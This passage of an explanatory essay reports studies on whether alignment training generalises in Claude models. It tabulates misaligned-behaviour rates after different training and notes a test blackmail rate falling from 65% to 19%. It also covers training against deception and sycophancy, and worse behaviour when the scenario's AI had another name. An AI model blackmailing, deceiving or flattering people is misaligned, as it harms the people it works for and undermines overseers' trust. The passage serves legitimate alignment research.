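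The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour on three such tests, for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of additional training.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
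| A larger set of dilemmas with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though each showed an AI turning down an opportunity very like those in the tests. Explanations helped much more. Training on advice to people worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas similar to the tests. The advice training used less than a twenty-eighth as much text, and the AI in it faced no dilemma of its own.

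The broader tests are better evidence of what the model learned. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of those audits. We would expect this if training on similar dilemmas taught the model to recognise a particular trap, while training on advice taught it something closer to the reasons for avoiding it.

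So the last premise of alignment by default can be roughly true for some training, but it doesn't seem to hold by default. The successful advice came from a careful process rather than from relying on crude ratings to lead the model to the right concept. Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that final rewriting step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%.

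Kutasov and colleagues also found that pretraining can cause bad behaviour. They attribute the original failures to safety training that had covered mostly ordinary chats, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on expectations about AIs that it had learned from pretraining text. They suspect that some of these expectations came from science fiction. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

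Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not target blackmail. This suggests that alignment training may work partly by changing which character the model predicts an AI will be, as well as by connecting a concept of goodness to the model's actions.

Other evidence on generalisation is mixed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training against ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer behavioural audits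 and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure, and their agents trained against several benchmarks at once, which may have made narrow solutions less successful. Training can therefore reduce deception across many tests without fixing a different problem.

All of these studies measure behaviour, so they don't show which internal representations the training changed. To test Wentworth's last premise more directly, researchers could find a direction that represents harm to others before alignment training, and measure how much it influences the model's choices before and after that training. If training attaches behaviour to that representation, the direction's influence should grow even in situations unlike the training examples. Researchers could repeat the test with the AI under another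 name, since Kutasov and colleagues found worse behaviour in that case.
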